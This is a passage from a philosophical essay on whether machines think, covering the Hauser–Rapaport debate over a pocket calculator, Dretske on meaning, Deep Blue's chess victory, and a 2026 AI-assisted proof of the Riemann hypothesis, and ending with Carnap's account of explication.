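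He then imagines that the robots build robots of their own, and that a robot philosopher wonders whether these are conscious. The philosopher knows how they work and what psychological laws they obey. Putnam sees no reason to suppose the philosopher is missing some further fact, and he thinks we are in the same position with Oscar. The question therefore "calls for a decision and not for a discovery", and until we decide, "Oscar is conscious" is neither true nor false. Putnam would decide in Oscar's favour. Refusing because Oscar's body is hard seems to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour. He also says that robots follow rules "in a sense", and that whether they do so in the same sense as we do depends on the same question.

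Defenders of the real-difference view can point out that, for Putnam, we have to decide whether to treat the robots as fellow members of our linguistic community, which is much more than choosing a verb. Wittgenstein thought following a rule depends on something close to this, and nobody could seriously make such a decision about a pocket calculator. The philosopher Rogers Albritton, who commented on the paper when it appeared, found Putnam "too ready to give robots the vote". He doubted parts of the set-up, including the idea that a robot could share our psychology in Putnam's sense. Yet he admitted that we might "helplessly" accept a robot that talked incessantly, in which case accepting it may not be a decision.

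People have widened the word "calculate" to cover shop calculators, and defenders of the distinction between people and machines can accept that. Even if everyone agreed that the accidental machine calculated, people would still want to distinguish it from a woman who can make mistakes and correct them.

### Machines that explain their work

A language model can explain that 25 times 20 is 500 because 25 times 2 is 50. It can point out the mistake when someone else answers 501, and sometimes when it gives that answer itself. In the argument about rules, calculators' inability to do these things was a reason to deny that they follow rules, so denying that a language model follows rules would require further reasons.

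*Asymmetric Communication* answers that following a rule involves a practice in which other people can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. But people evaluate and correct the answers of language models every day. Defenders of this reply need a stricter condition, perhaps that the system treats a correction as a reason to think it was wrong. Researchers can partly check this. They can tell a model that its right answers are wrong and see whether it gives way. If it always does, it has not mastered the rule, just as a pupil who did the same would not have mastered multiplication. They can also alter a step in the model's explanation and see whether its answer changes.

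Defenders can't demand endless justification, because people can't supply it. Wittgenstein says that when his justifications run out, he is inclined to say "This is simply what I do." People reach that point through training, and neural networks do too, in a different way. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), artificial agents start with no language and learn from rewards for a shared task. They come to use certain signals consistently for their own states, although nobody gives them a rule for doing so. The paper concludes that the signals meet Wittgenstein's criteria for a language game, his term for a shared activity in which words have their use.

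The agents show that regular, publicly checkable signalling can arise without a stated rule. But the paper describes their behaviour only as consistent with a rule, and the copying pupil's 500 is also consistent with one. To say that the agents follow a rule in the stronger sense, we would want signs that they distinguish a wrong signal from a merely unusual one, for instance by correcting the wrong one.

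### Past usage and Proudfoot's reading

The argument may also describe only how people used to speak. The dictionary Mays consulted contrasted machines with conscious beings, and Rapaport notes that a 1958 Merriam-Webster dictionary described machines as unintelligent. This usage may partly explain why "A machine thinks" sounded like nonsense in the 1930s. The *Blue Book* remark is open to this objection. The argument about rules is much less open to it, because teachers still need to know whether a pupil worked out an answer or copied it, whatever they call the difference. But this shows only that the difference is real, and English speakers may still use "calculate" for both.

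Wittgenstein may not have meant to rule out thinking machines. Philosophers sympathetic to him have usually read him as an opponent of the idea, but Diane Proudfoot questions that reading in *Wittgenstein and Turing on AI* (2025) and finds him less hostile. The texts give her some support. Nyiri reports in *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness* that Wittgenstein wrote in a 1930 notebook, "Thinking is the use of symbols". In the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that we say only of human beings, and what is like them, that they think, which leaves room for a machine that is enough like a human being.

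In their earlier paper, Proudfoot and Copeland took a stricter view, reading Wittgenstein as holding that machines do not resemble people in any way that matters and that anything that thinks must also do other things. On their account, though, he ties our grounds for saying that something has a mind to how human beings happen to look and behave, and engineers could build a machine that looked and behaved more like us. A robot that counted chairs, paid bills and argued over the change would resemble a person much more than a pocket calculator does. A program that only answers questions is harder to classify, since it talks like a person but has no face and does nothing else.

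## Whether a pocket calculator thinks

The philosopher Larry Hauser argues that a pocket calculator thinks, even though it has no face and cannot hold a conversation. In the exchange that he and Rapaport presented in 1991, Hauser calls his own calculator Cal and bases his argument on two of the three conflicting statements about calculators.

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. Therefore, Cal thinks.

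Both premises look obvious. Hauser calls calculation a paradigm case of thought, and nobody would say that a girl doing long division in her head had stopped thinking. We also all say that calculators add, subtract, multiply and divide. Yet most people reject the conclusion that calculators think. Hauser finds it ironic that philosophers used to deny that animals had minds because animals cannot do things like mathematics, but now deny that machines have minds because machines lack the feelings and senses that animals have.

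One objection is that the argument uses a word in two senses, as in "Banks lend money; the river has two banks; so the river lends money". Cal may "calculate" only in a weaker sense than people do. Hauser considers four things that a person's calculating might have and Cal's might lack: consciousness, autonomy, intentionality and unity. He rejects any objection whose standard for thinking would imply that people don't think, or that we can't tell whether they do.

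### Consciousness and autonomy

According to the objection from consciousness, Cal is not really calculating unless there is something it is like to be Cal. Hauser replies, much as Turing did, that if we had to establish that our neighbours are conscious before crediting them with thought, we ought to doubt whether they think. We don't doubt it, so consciousness can't be our test for thought.

This reply proves less than Hauser needs. A doctor uses a blood test to decide whether a patient has malaria, but malaria is not the same thing as a positive test. Similarly, we may rely on what our neighbours say and do when part of what we are deciding is whether they are conscious. We also have much more evidence about them than about Cal, since they have brains like ours, wince when hurt and describe their dreams. So the same standard could fairly give different answers for the neighbours and for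 Cal. Hauser's reply works better against a critic who accepts no outward evidence of consciousness.

The objection from autonomy is that computers "can only do what we tell them". Hauser asks how we know that people are any freer. If we know it from an inner sense of freedom, we are relying again on something nobody can observe in anyone else. If we disregard that inner sense, we can't be sure that we are free ourselves.

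William Rapaport, the computer scientist in the exchange, adds that people's make-up limits them too. He points out that calculators can surprise their owners. On many models, typing 2, pressing × and then pressing = repeatedly gives 4, 8, 16 and so on, although the manual often doesn't mention it. The calculator does more than anyone deliberately told it to do, though nobody would call it free because of this.

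### Dretske on what numerals mean

Hauser takes the objection from intentionality more seriously. In Searle's version, a computer's symbols are about something only for us. Hauser suspects this is the objection from consciousness again, because Searle offers no outward sign of whether symbols mean anything to whoever uses them. He prefers Dretske's version, which does offer such a sign.

Dretske holds that meaning depends on causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the examples that smoke means fire and that the number of rings in a tree stump represents the tree's age. Similarly, the sight or sound of a dog can prompt a person to think "dog", and for Dretske such connections give the word its meaning. A computer can store the fact that dogs are animals in a line of code, but no dog has ever caused it to produce the word.

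Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, concludes that computers do not even do arithmetic, because they manipulate electrical impulses to which people have assigned numerical meanings. He also distinguishes what an agent does with an instrument from what the instrument does. When a woman multiplies 25 by 20 on a calculator, she does the multiplying, and the calculator shifts impulses around. If Dretske is right, Hauser's second premise is false.

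Hauser first objects that, on Dretske's account, most of the words in Helen Keller's books would have meant little or nothing to her, because the American author lost her sight and hearing before she was two. He thinks this is absurd, since someone blind from birth can know that fire engines are red, and that colour is related to sight roughly as tone is to hearing. Rapaport replies that even Keller had causal connections with things, through touch. Her case therefore shows that the connections can be limited and indirect, but not that a thinker could do without them, and Hauser partly admits this.

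Hauser's second answer is more to the point, because Cal's symbols are numerals rather than words for dogs or colours, and nobody can see or touch a number. Hauser argues that Dretske can ask, at most, that Cal be able to apply numerals by counting something. A person cut off from all outside sensation could still count breaths, or the number of times they carried a 1 in a sum. So Hauser thinks it would be enough if Cal could count key presses, or how often it had repeated a step in its program.

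Rapaport objects that Cal can't do that, because it is only a pocket calculator. He instead defends Cal by arguing that it links the numerals on its keys and display with numbers inside it, which are structures in its wiring, and the + key with an operation. But he admits that these inner "numbers" are arguably just more numerals. If they are, Cal has only linked symbols with other symbols, and Dretske has no reason to concede.

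In *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, Beckermann disputes the contrast behind the theory, that people respond to the meaning of symbols and machines respond only to the symbols. Beckermann argues that a symbol's having a meaning does not affect behaviour even in people. For example, a warning in Finnish has a meaning, but it won't stop a driver who knows no Finnish. This places the difference in the reader rather than the symbol, and Dretske could still say that Cal is like the driver.

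Dretske thought that nonliving things could have intentionality. According to *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, he held that "original" intentionality, the kind nobody has to assign, is so common that you can buy it at a hardware store in the form of a compass. The direction of the needle depends on where north is, whether or not anyone is looking. Cal's display depends on how many apples are on the table only if somebody counts them and types in the number, so on this view Cal lacks the original intentionality that a compass has.

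### A laptop that imitates Cal

The objection from unity goes back to the old idea that a mind, unlike a body, has no parts. Rapaport finds this idea vague and outdated, but Hauser also gives a better version. Perhaps a thing can think, or even calculate, only if it has enough different mental abilities that work together. That would exclude Cal but not Helen Keller.

Hauser replies by imagining that someone programs his laptop, Sparky, to do the same sums as Cal by the same steps. He thinks it would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't, just because Sparky can also run other programs. Hauser would be calculating if he worked through Cal's procedure with pencil and paper, so he sees no reason to use a different word when Cal does it. He also counters the objection by quoting Dretske's remark that we don't think someone is unable to love because they can't do differential calculus.

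Searle would say that the person follows the steps consciously and the machine does not, which brings back the first objection. Apart from that objection, Hauser's argument that Cal calculates is a good one. It does not show that Cal thinks, because someone can accept everything Hauser says about the steps and still deny that following them is thinking.

### Minimal and maximal thinking

In his comments, published as *Because mere calculating isn't thinking* (1993), Rapaport says he can find no basis for denying that Cal calculates. He holds that anything that carries out a procedure for calculating calculates, and that Cal carries one out, though someone might say that only the person using an abacus calculates, not the abacus. He therefore treats all four objections as attacks on the first premise.

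"Calculating is thinking" can mean several things, because each of its three words, even "is", has more than one reading. "Calculating" can mean doing arithmetic, or it can mean computing in Turing's much wider sense. "Thinking" can be minimal (having at least one mental ability) or maximal (having all or most of them). Rapaport roughly equates maximal thinking with being able to pass Turing's test.

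| What "calculating is thinking" might mean | Rapaport's verdict |
|---|---|
| Whatever does arithmetic thinks | True of minimal thinking, false of maximal |
| Whatever thinks does arithmetic | False |
| Whatever computes thinks | False |
| Whatever thinks computes | True, but controversial |
| Calculating and thinking are the same thing | False |

The fourth row is the working assumption of researchers who study the mind as a kind of computation, and it is easily confused with the third. All thinking could be computing even if most computing, such as printing payslips, is not thinking. Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, likewise separates the claim that computers can or do think from the claim that thinking is computing. He confirms in his reply to Rapaport that he meant only the first row.

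Rapaport concludes that the argument is sound for minimal thinking but "unastounding", like the claim that a thermostat has beliefs, which he also accepts in a weak sense. The argument fails for maximal thinking because Cal has no general theory of arithmetic and can't set its own problems or interpret its own answers. Rapaport thinks an ordinary laptop doesn't do much better, because word processing is not a mental ability and the laptop's programs are unrelated to one another. He allows that a gigantic program whose calculator, database, email and everything else shared all their data might deserve to be called thinking.

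### Lake Michigan and the cat

Hauser denies that his conclusion is unexciting, since Searle and Dretske refuse to credit the calculator Cal with even one mental ability. They therefore deny that Cal thinks even minimally, as Descartes did with cats.

Hauser also denies that "thinking" has two senses. Rapaport says that thinking comes in degrees, with people at one end and pocket calculators nearer the other. If so, Hauser argues, his calculator, Cal, and Rapaport think in the same sense, though to very different degrees. Similarly, Lake Michigan and a glass both contain water in the same sense, though the lake contains far more. Hauser holds that anyone who claims a word is ambiguous has to prove it, and he quotes Searle's rule: "One does not multiply meanings beyond necessity."

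Hauser's cat, Mary Jane, is a problem for Turing's test as a standard for thinking. She knows where her food bowl is and often wants to go out, but she could never pass the test, and neither could a chimpanzee or a porpoise. If passing were the standard, no animal would think in the sense that people do.

Hauser is probably right that "thinking" has only one sense. When a word has two senses, using it once for both usually sounds like a joke, as in "She left in a taxi and a rage". "The woman and the calculator were both thinking" doesn't sound like a joke. But most people would call it false, which doesn't support Hauser's claim that calculators think.

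His comparison can also be used against him. The glass contains water in the same sense as Lake Michigan, but it is not a lake. "Lake" has a single sense here and still requires a certain amount of water. If "think" works like "lake", Cal could have a little of what thinkers have and still not think. The cat shows that thinking can't require as much as Turing's test does, but it might well require more than Cal has. A cat that remembers where the bowl is and goes there because she is hungry has several abilities that work together.

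Hauser asks how many abilities a thinker needs, which ones, and why. It is fair to complain that Rapaport doesn't say, but the line between a pond and a lake is also inexact, since nobody can say exactly how big a lake has to be.

### From a calculator to a card

Rapaport tests how far Hauser's argument reaches by imagining simpler and simpler devices.

- Cal Jr. can add but cannot subtract, multiply or divide.
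- MiniCal can only add 2 and 3.
- MicroCal, which Rapaport attributes to Dijkstra, is a card with the question "2 + 3 =" on the front and the answer, "5", on the back.
- NanoCal is a piece of paper with "2 + 3 = 5" written on it.

Rapaport says that Hauser, to be consistent, should accept that MiniCal thinks. Rapaport is tempted to say that we cross a boundary somewhere around the card. He suggests that the boundary lies between physical devices that execute programs and things that just sit there, such as a book of mathematical tables or a printout of Cal's own program.

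Calculating must take more than being a physical device that carries out a procedure. If someone fitted MicroCal with a button and a small motor that turns the card over, it would be a physical device that carries out a very short procedure, but hardly anyone would say that it calculates. MiniCal doesn't seem to calculate either. It can give only one answer to only one question, so nothing in it makes it an adding machine rather than a machine for displaying 5. It could have exactly the same insides if its makers had meant it to divide 10 by 2.

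It makes more sense to say that a machine calculates only if its answer depends on the numbers someone enters. Cal Jr. meets this condition, because it gives 5 for 2 + 3 and 6 for 2 + 4. It is less clear whether a machine calculates if it stores the hundred sums of two single digits and looks each one up, much as a child who knows by heart that 7 times 8 is 56 remembers the answer without calculating it. Cal can't rely on stored answers, because there are about 10¹⁶ possible additions of eight-digit numbers, far too many for a pocket calculator to store. It has to work out each answer from the digits.

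The series also raises a problem for the first premise. If Cal Jr. thinks only because it calculates, an engineer could stop it thinking by replacing its adding circuit with a stored list of the same sums. Hauser might reply that looking a sum up is remembering, which is also a kind of thinking. But then the motorised card would seem to think too, and Hauser would be well down the slippery slope "from professor to paramecium to paperweight" that he warns of at the start of his essay.

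### Which premise gives way

The second premise holds up well unless Dretske is right about meaning. The first is weaker, as an argument of the same form shows:

1. Digging is exercise.
2. The excavator digs.
3. Therefore, the excavator gets exercise.

An excavator digs in the same sense as a man with a spade, and digging is exercise for the man, but it doesn't follow that the excavator gets exercise. The argument fails even though no word changes its meaning, because "digging is exercise" is about people, and perhaps other animals, rather than everything that digs. "Calculating is thinking" may be a sentence of this kind. It was true when only people calculated, because people have to understand the problem, keep figures in mind and watch for mistakes.

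Hauser could answer that exercise is an effect of digging on the digger's body, whereas calculating is itself a form of thinking, as waltzing is a form of dancing. The dispute depends on whether calculating is a form of thinking, and his story about Sparky doesn't settle that, because it shows only that Cal and a person can go through the same steps. One of Rapaport's examples suggests that even people can go through the steps without the thinking. Someone who never learned to add follows instructions for using a calculator. Rapaport says that this person is adding, but can truthfully say "I don't know how to add". The person is no doubt thinking about which key to press next, but need not be thinking about numbers.

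Minimal thinking doesn't justify the premise either. Cal thinks in this minimal sense only if its calculating is a mental ability. Rapaport grants this with little argument but refuses to count word processing as a mental ability, even though checking a page for spelling mistakes takes thought when a person does it. If a "mental ability" is anything that people do by thinking, then Cal and a spelling checker both have one, but we learn nothing new about either. If the ability has to be mental in the machine as well, the premise assumes what Hauser set out to prove.

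Hauser and Rapaport disagree mostly about the word "think". Both hold that Cal does arithmetic, that this counts as one mental ability, and that Cal lacks most of the others. If they gave up the word, they would still disagree about whether a pocket calculator can count key presses, but Rapaport's verdict doesn't depend on that. They could no longer argue about whether "thinking" has one sense or two, which is a question about English.

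Hauser and Dretske could give up the words "think" and "calculate" and still disagree about whether the numeral 5 is about anything for Cal. If someone added a slot that counts coins as they drop in, "5" would appear because there were five coins. The display would then depend on the coins as a compass needle depends on north, and a causal theory could allow that the numeral has a meaning of its own. The adding circuit would be unchanged, so Hauser would say that the machine had been calculating all along. Dretske might still disagree, because in his 1986 paper he also requires symbols to have some relevance for whatever manipulates them, and the number of coins makes no difference to the machine.

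## Chess, mathematical proof and what counts as an achievement

People are not impressed when a pocket calculator multiplies 25 by 20. They were far more impressed in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and again in November 2026, when a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. Both times, some people suggested that the success meant less if the machine had not really been thinking. Falk's remark that a submarine is no less an achievement because it can't do the backstroke is a reason to doubt this. But a submarine is its builders' achievement, and it is harder to say whose achievement a winning move or a proof is.

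### How Deep Blue chose its moves

Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match in New York. Its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, explained how it worked in *Deep Blue* (2002). The machine looked ahead through possible moves and replies and scored each position it reached using some 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. It then chose the move that guaranteed the best score, assuming Kasparov always found the best reply.

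A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking twelve turns ahead, six for each side, would mean following about 35¹², or 3.4 × 10¹⁸, sequences of moves. Deep Blue examined about 126 million positions a second on average, so it would have needed about 850 years per move to follow them all.

Deep Blue avoided nearly all of this work by skipping replies that could not affect its choice. Suppose White has found a move that keeps the game level and is now considering another. If the first reply White looks at wins White's queen for nothing, White can reject the move without looking at Black's other replies. At best, this method cuts the work to about 2 × 35⁶, or 3.7 billion positions, which Deep Blue could examine in half a minute. It usually had about three minutes for a move and used the rest of the time to follow captures, checks and other forcing moves much further ahead.

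### Flying without flapping

Three days after the match, the computer scientist Drew McDermott wrote in the New York Times that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that a plane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. He did not find the machine very intelligent, since it could not even talk about the game it had just won. But he rejected the argument that a machine can't be intelligent if it only searches blindly, because any scientific theory of intelligence will have to explain it by processes that are not themselves intelligent. A grandmaster who sees a good move at once relies on billions of nerve cells that know nothing about chess.

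The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had already used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he predicted that a program that could beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In February 1996, Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, though Kasparov went on to win the match. Hofstadter then told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said "you can bypass deep thinking in playing chess", just as you can fly without flapping your wings.

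McDermott and Hofstadter agree that Deep Blue found strong moves in a very different way from a grandmaster. McDermott uses "thinking about chess" to mean working out good moves, which can be done in more than one way. Hofstadter uses "thought" for only one of those ways. Their dispute over Deep Blue seems to be mostly verbal, because it is hard to see what they would still disagree about if they gave up both expressions. The comparison with planes can't show which use is correct, because it only works if "think" is like "fly" and not like "swim".

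Searle denies that Deep Blue played chess at all. In *I Married a Computer* (1999), he adapts his Chinese room so that the symbols stand for chess positions and moves. The man inside could win every game without knowing that he was playing chess. Searle says that Deep Blue didn't know either, and that Kasparov's real opponents were the engineers and programmers.

This argument is weaker for chess than for Chinese. The Chinese word for "hamburger" stands for something outside the language, but a bishop is defined by how it moves, and two people can play by post without any pieces. Deep Blue's symbol for a bishop had the same role in its calculations as a bishop has in the game. But Searle is right that playing usually involves more than making legal moves. A player tries to win and knows that there is an opponent, and we have no reason to believe that Deep Blue did either. Someone who says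 that Deep Blue played chess can accept this and use "play" more broadly. Their disagreement with Searle would then be only about the word, unless they also disagreed about whether the symbols meant anything to the machine.

### The AI effect

The computer scientist Larry Tesler said around 1970 that "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Hofstadter made the remark famous, but his version has "AI" in place of "intelligence", which makes it a remark about what researchers call their field. In *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history of AI, Pamela McCorduck wrote that each time someone got a computer to do something new, such as play a good game of draughts, critics said that it wasn't thinking. People now call this the AI effect, usually to complain that the critics move the standard whenever a machine reaches it.

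The critics can reply that they have learned something about the task. In 1958, the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Deep Blue showed that fast search and carefully tuned scores for positions were enough to build one, and it could do little besides play chess.

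Many able people had thought that only a general intelligence could beat a chess champion, so Chomsky was too dismissive when he said that a program beating a grandmaster is about as interesting as a bulldozer winning an Olympic weightlifting contest. Nobody had thought that only an athlete could lift a heavy weight.

Changing your mind about what a task requires is different from raising the standard. A teacher who hears a pupil recite a French poem perfectly may conclude that she knows French. If he finds out that she learned the sounds from a recording, he will withdraw that conclusion, because he now sees that a pupil can recite a poem without knowing the language. He still means the same thing by "knowing French".

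Four questions help to tell a corrected belief from a shifted standard:

1. Before the machine succeeded, what did the person say the task required?
2. Has anyone found out that the machine succeeded without it?
3. Would the person have said that the machine was thinking if it had turned out to have what they expected?
4. Do they apply the same standard to people?

Hofstadter does well on all four. He had written that a champion chess program would be generally intelligent, but Deep Blue wasn't. He would presumably have been satisfied by a machine that got bored with chess and asked to talk about poetry. He still called Kasparov a deep thinker because Kasparov played by thinking, even though a machine could win without thinking.

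If someone held that playing good chess is a kind of thinking, whatever the method, and dropped that claim after the match, they changed their standard for what counts as thinking. Someone who would have denied that any machine thinks, however it worked, kept the same standard, but they never treated the match as a test of whether machines think.

Kasparov is harder to classify because his view of Deep Blue changed. In Time magazine in 1996, he wrote that he had sensed a new kind of intelligence across the table. In *Deep Thinking* (2017), he wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is. By then he knew much more about how it worked, though having lost to it may also have lowered his opinion of it.

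### A proof that nobody had read

The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859 as a claim about where a certain function equals zero. It amounts to a limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. Near a large number *n*, roughly one number in ln *n* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these proportions gives an estimate of about 78,628 primes below a million. The true number is 78,498, about 130 fewer. The hypothesis implies that the error for primes up to *x* is less than √*x* × ln *x* / (8π) once *x* is above 2,657. For a million, this limit is about 550.

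On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says this is probably more Lean than people have written in total. Volunteers checked the proof within a day. They confirmed that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the number theorist Michael Rubinstein reports that he also ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors.

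These checks show that the proof is correct, but not who had which idea. The main evidence for that is Alpöge's own account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says he was combining two very different ideas in a simplified "toy" problem and guided the work to the right full-scale version, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

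His main example builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem about curves. Stepanov showed that an equation has few solutions by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a fivefold zero, there can be at most 20 solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart of a repeated zero, but Alpöge and Claude got a similar effect from a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift acts like one more repetition. Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts for primes up to *X*, which would be 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians.

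Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so his praise warrants some caution. But he also gives up credit he could have kept, and he admits he has little mastery of some of the mathematics later in the argument.

The problem was not easy for Claude. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt, published in August, that failed to prove the hypothesis, though Claude did improve on a longstanding result about the minimum share of the function's zeros that obey it. In Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says this earlier work showed that AI can do "interesting mathematical research", and not only solve the problems people give it.

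### What the commentators disagree about

Most commentators on the proof have not used the word "think". Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook us in what may be the hardest of "human mental endeavours". McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, hopes it will change the minds of people who believe AI is only a kind of autocomplete.

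Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but compares it with Deep Blue's victory, a special-purpose use of "brute force" that did not carry over to much else. A mathematician in Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* had used the same comparison to say how historic an earlier AI result on the equations of fluid flow was. Marcus also stresses how much Alpöge guided the work, and argues that the method relied on Lean and its huge library of mathematics, which have no equivalent in fields such as medicine.

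The last point is a good one. No tool can catch mistakes in a business plan the way Lean can in a proof. Williams also thinks AI models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The comparison with Deep Blue is otherwise rather loose, because Deep Blue's special chips could only play chess, while Claude is a general language model that people also use to write letters and programs.

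There is little evidence for "brute force" either. Marcus gives the proof's length as 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the real length was about 60,000. We can't tell much about the idea behind the proof even from the corrected length. Rubinstein also lists a shortened version, dated only five days after the release. Marcus had not heard of any new techniques in the proof, but the chain of theta lifts sounds like one.

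The four questions about chess apply here too, because people had said in advance what they expected a proof to require. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize such problems partly because they are fairly sure that a solution will need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who calls the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named for decades as a warning sign of dangerous AI. If the proof does contain a new connection, anyone who said that finding one would take thought, and now denies that it did, needs to explain why. If the proof turns out to be an enormous search through familiar tricks, the same person can reasonably say that the problem needed less than everyone supposed.

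Mathematicians will have to understand the proof before they can tell. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician well known for his work with Lean, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". With help from AI systems, Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but does not fully prove any of them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation, which is also incomplete because it leaves out one essential estimate.

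Some critics dispute the word "proof" instead. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, point out that mathematicians have traditionally been able to grasp proofs and explain them to one another, which lets them check a theorem for themselves instead of taking anyone's word for it. According to Alpöge, the mathematician Akhil Mathew suggested an earlier problem that Alpöge solved with AI. Mathew made a similar complaint about that result, telling Fortune (2026) that one can check that it is correct, but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

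If both sides gave up the word "proof", they could agree that computers have checked every step and that no person has read them all. They would still disagree about how valuable it is to know that a theorem is true without knowing why. That real disagreement is about what people understand, and it would remain even if everyone agreed that Claude had been thinking.

### The result, the credit and the mental activity

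In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement consists of a process and the product it leads to. The process has to be difficult, which for Bradford means it takes a good deal of effort. The person also has to cause the product competently, by knowing enough about what they are doing and how it brings the product about. A lucky guess is not an achievement, and neither is riding to the top of a mountain in a helicopter. The product itself can be worthless. Standing on a summit isn't useful, but climbing to it can still be a great achievement.

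A proof can be useful regardless of who or what produced it. Yates explains that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then...", and all of them now hold without the "if". They would still hold if Wittgenstein's accidental machine had printed the proof. The score of a chess match has no such use. A game is worth watching mainly for how the players play it, much as a climb is worth more than a helicopter ride to the same summit. This may be why it mattered so much in 1997 whether Deep Blue was thinking, and why people still play chess now that machines play it better.

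Deep Blue's designers meet Bradford's conditions easily. Hsu began designing a chess chip in 1985, twelve years before the match. The team knew how their machine picked its moves, although none of them could have beaten Kasparov. Alpöge's case is less clear. He had prepared for the problem since his student days and steered the work towards the right setting, but he did not fully understand the argument he released. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulate him on "this achievement" without mentioning Claude, while Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, makes his contribution sound much smaller by calling it "judicious and patient prompting". A full record of the conversations would help to settle who suggested what without anyone having to define "thinking" first.

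People can also dispute credit without disagreeing about machines. Smithsonian Magazine describes such a dispute, which followed OpenAI's solution of the fluid-flow problem in September. OpenAI had started work after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the great open problems. The rumours turned out to be about Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster.

In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that as machines take over more of the work, they produce good results for which no person can claim much credit. They compare this "achievement gap" with the better-known responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and nobody seems to be to blame. Claude's suggestion about the chain of theta lifts may be an example of an achievement gap, since Alpöge did not think of it and the people who trained Claude presumably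 did not foresee it. The gap was smaller for Deep Blue, because its designers had worked out the method that produced its moves, even if the moves surprised them.

The gap would close if Claude itself deserved the credit. Cutts (2026) writes in *AI is turning math into a science* that mathematicians have been "telescope and astronomer in one", and that AI is changing this. Nobody credits a telescope with a discovery. On Bradford's account, Claude would be more than a telescope only if it made an effort and knew what it was doing. Computing time probably doesn't count as effort here. If it did, Deep Blue would have made a huge effort when it examined some 23 billion positions for a single move. It is harder to say whether Claude knew what it was doing, and people can argue about that without using the word "think".

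If English speakers agreed to call Deep Blue's search "thinking", McDermott and Hofstadter would have nothing left to argue about in chess. But the agreement would not change how much credit Deep Blue or its designers deserve. Calling what Claude does "thinking" would not make the Riemann proof more useful or easier to understand, either.

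## Redefining a word on purpose

People sometimes redefine a word because they expect to gain something by it, as astronomers did in 2006 when they voted for a definition of "planet" that left Pluto out. The best-known account of how to do this well is in Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), which calls replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one "explication". Carnap thought it made little sense to ask whether the new concept is correct, because the old one is too vague to settle that, and that we can only ask whether the new one is satisfactory.

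### Carnap's four conditions

One of Carnap's examples is the word "fish". People once used it for almost any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, which Carnap calls *piscis*: a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water and has gills throughout its life. He gives four conditions for a good replacement.

- **Similarity:** people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one. Salmon and herring are fish on both definitions. The match need not be close, so zoologists were free to drop whales.
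- **Exactness:** explicit rules determine when the concept applies, and they connect it to other scientific concepts, such as "vertebrate".
- **Fruitfulness:** the concept appears in many general statements. Animals that live in water may have little else in common, but someone who knows that an animal is a *piscis* can predict a good deal about its heart and how it breathes.
- **Simplicity:** the concept is as simple as the other three conditions allow. Carnap considered this the least important.

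The zoologists made a choice, but what they had learned about whales made it a good one. The decision view tends to overlook that facts can make one choice much more useful than another, even if no fact forces us to extend or narrow a word.

They can also make an old choice of definition look worse. The axolotl, a Mexican salamander that usually keeps its gills for life, meets every condition in Carnap's definition of *piscis*. Biologists who classify animals by descent no longer treat fish as a single natural group, because lungfish are more closely related to us than to salmon.

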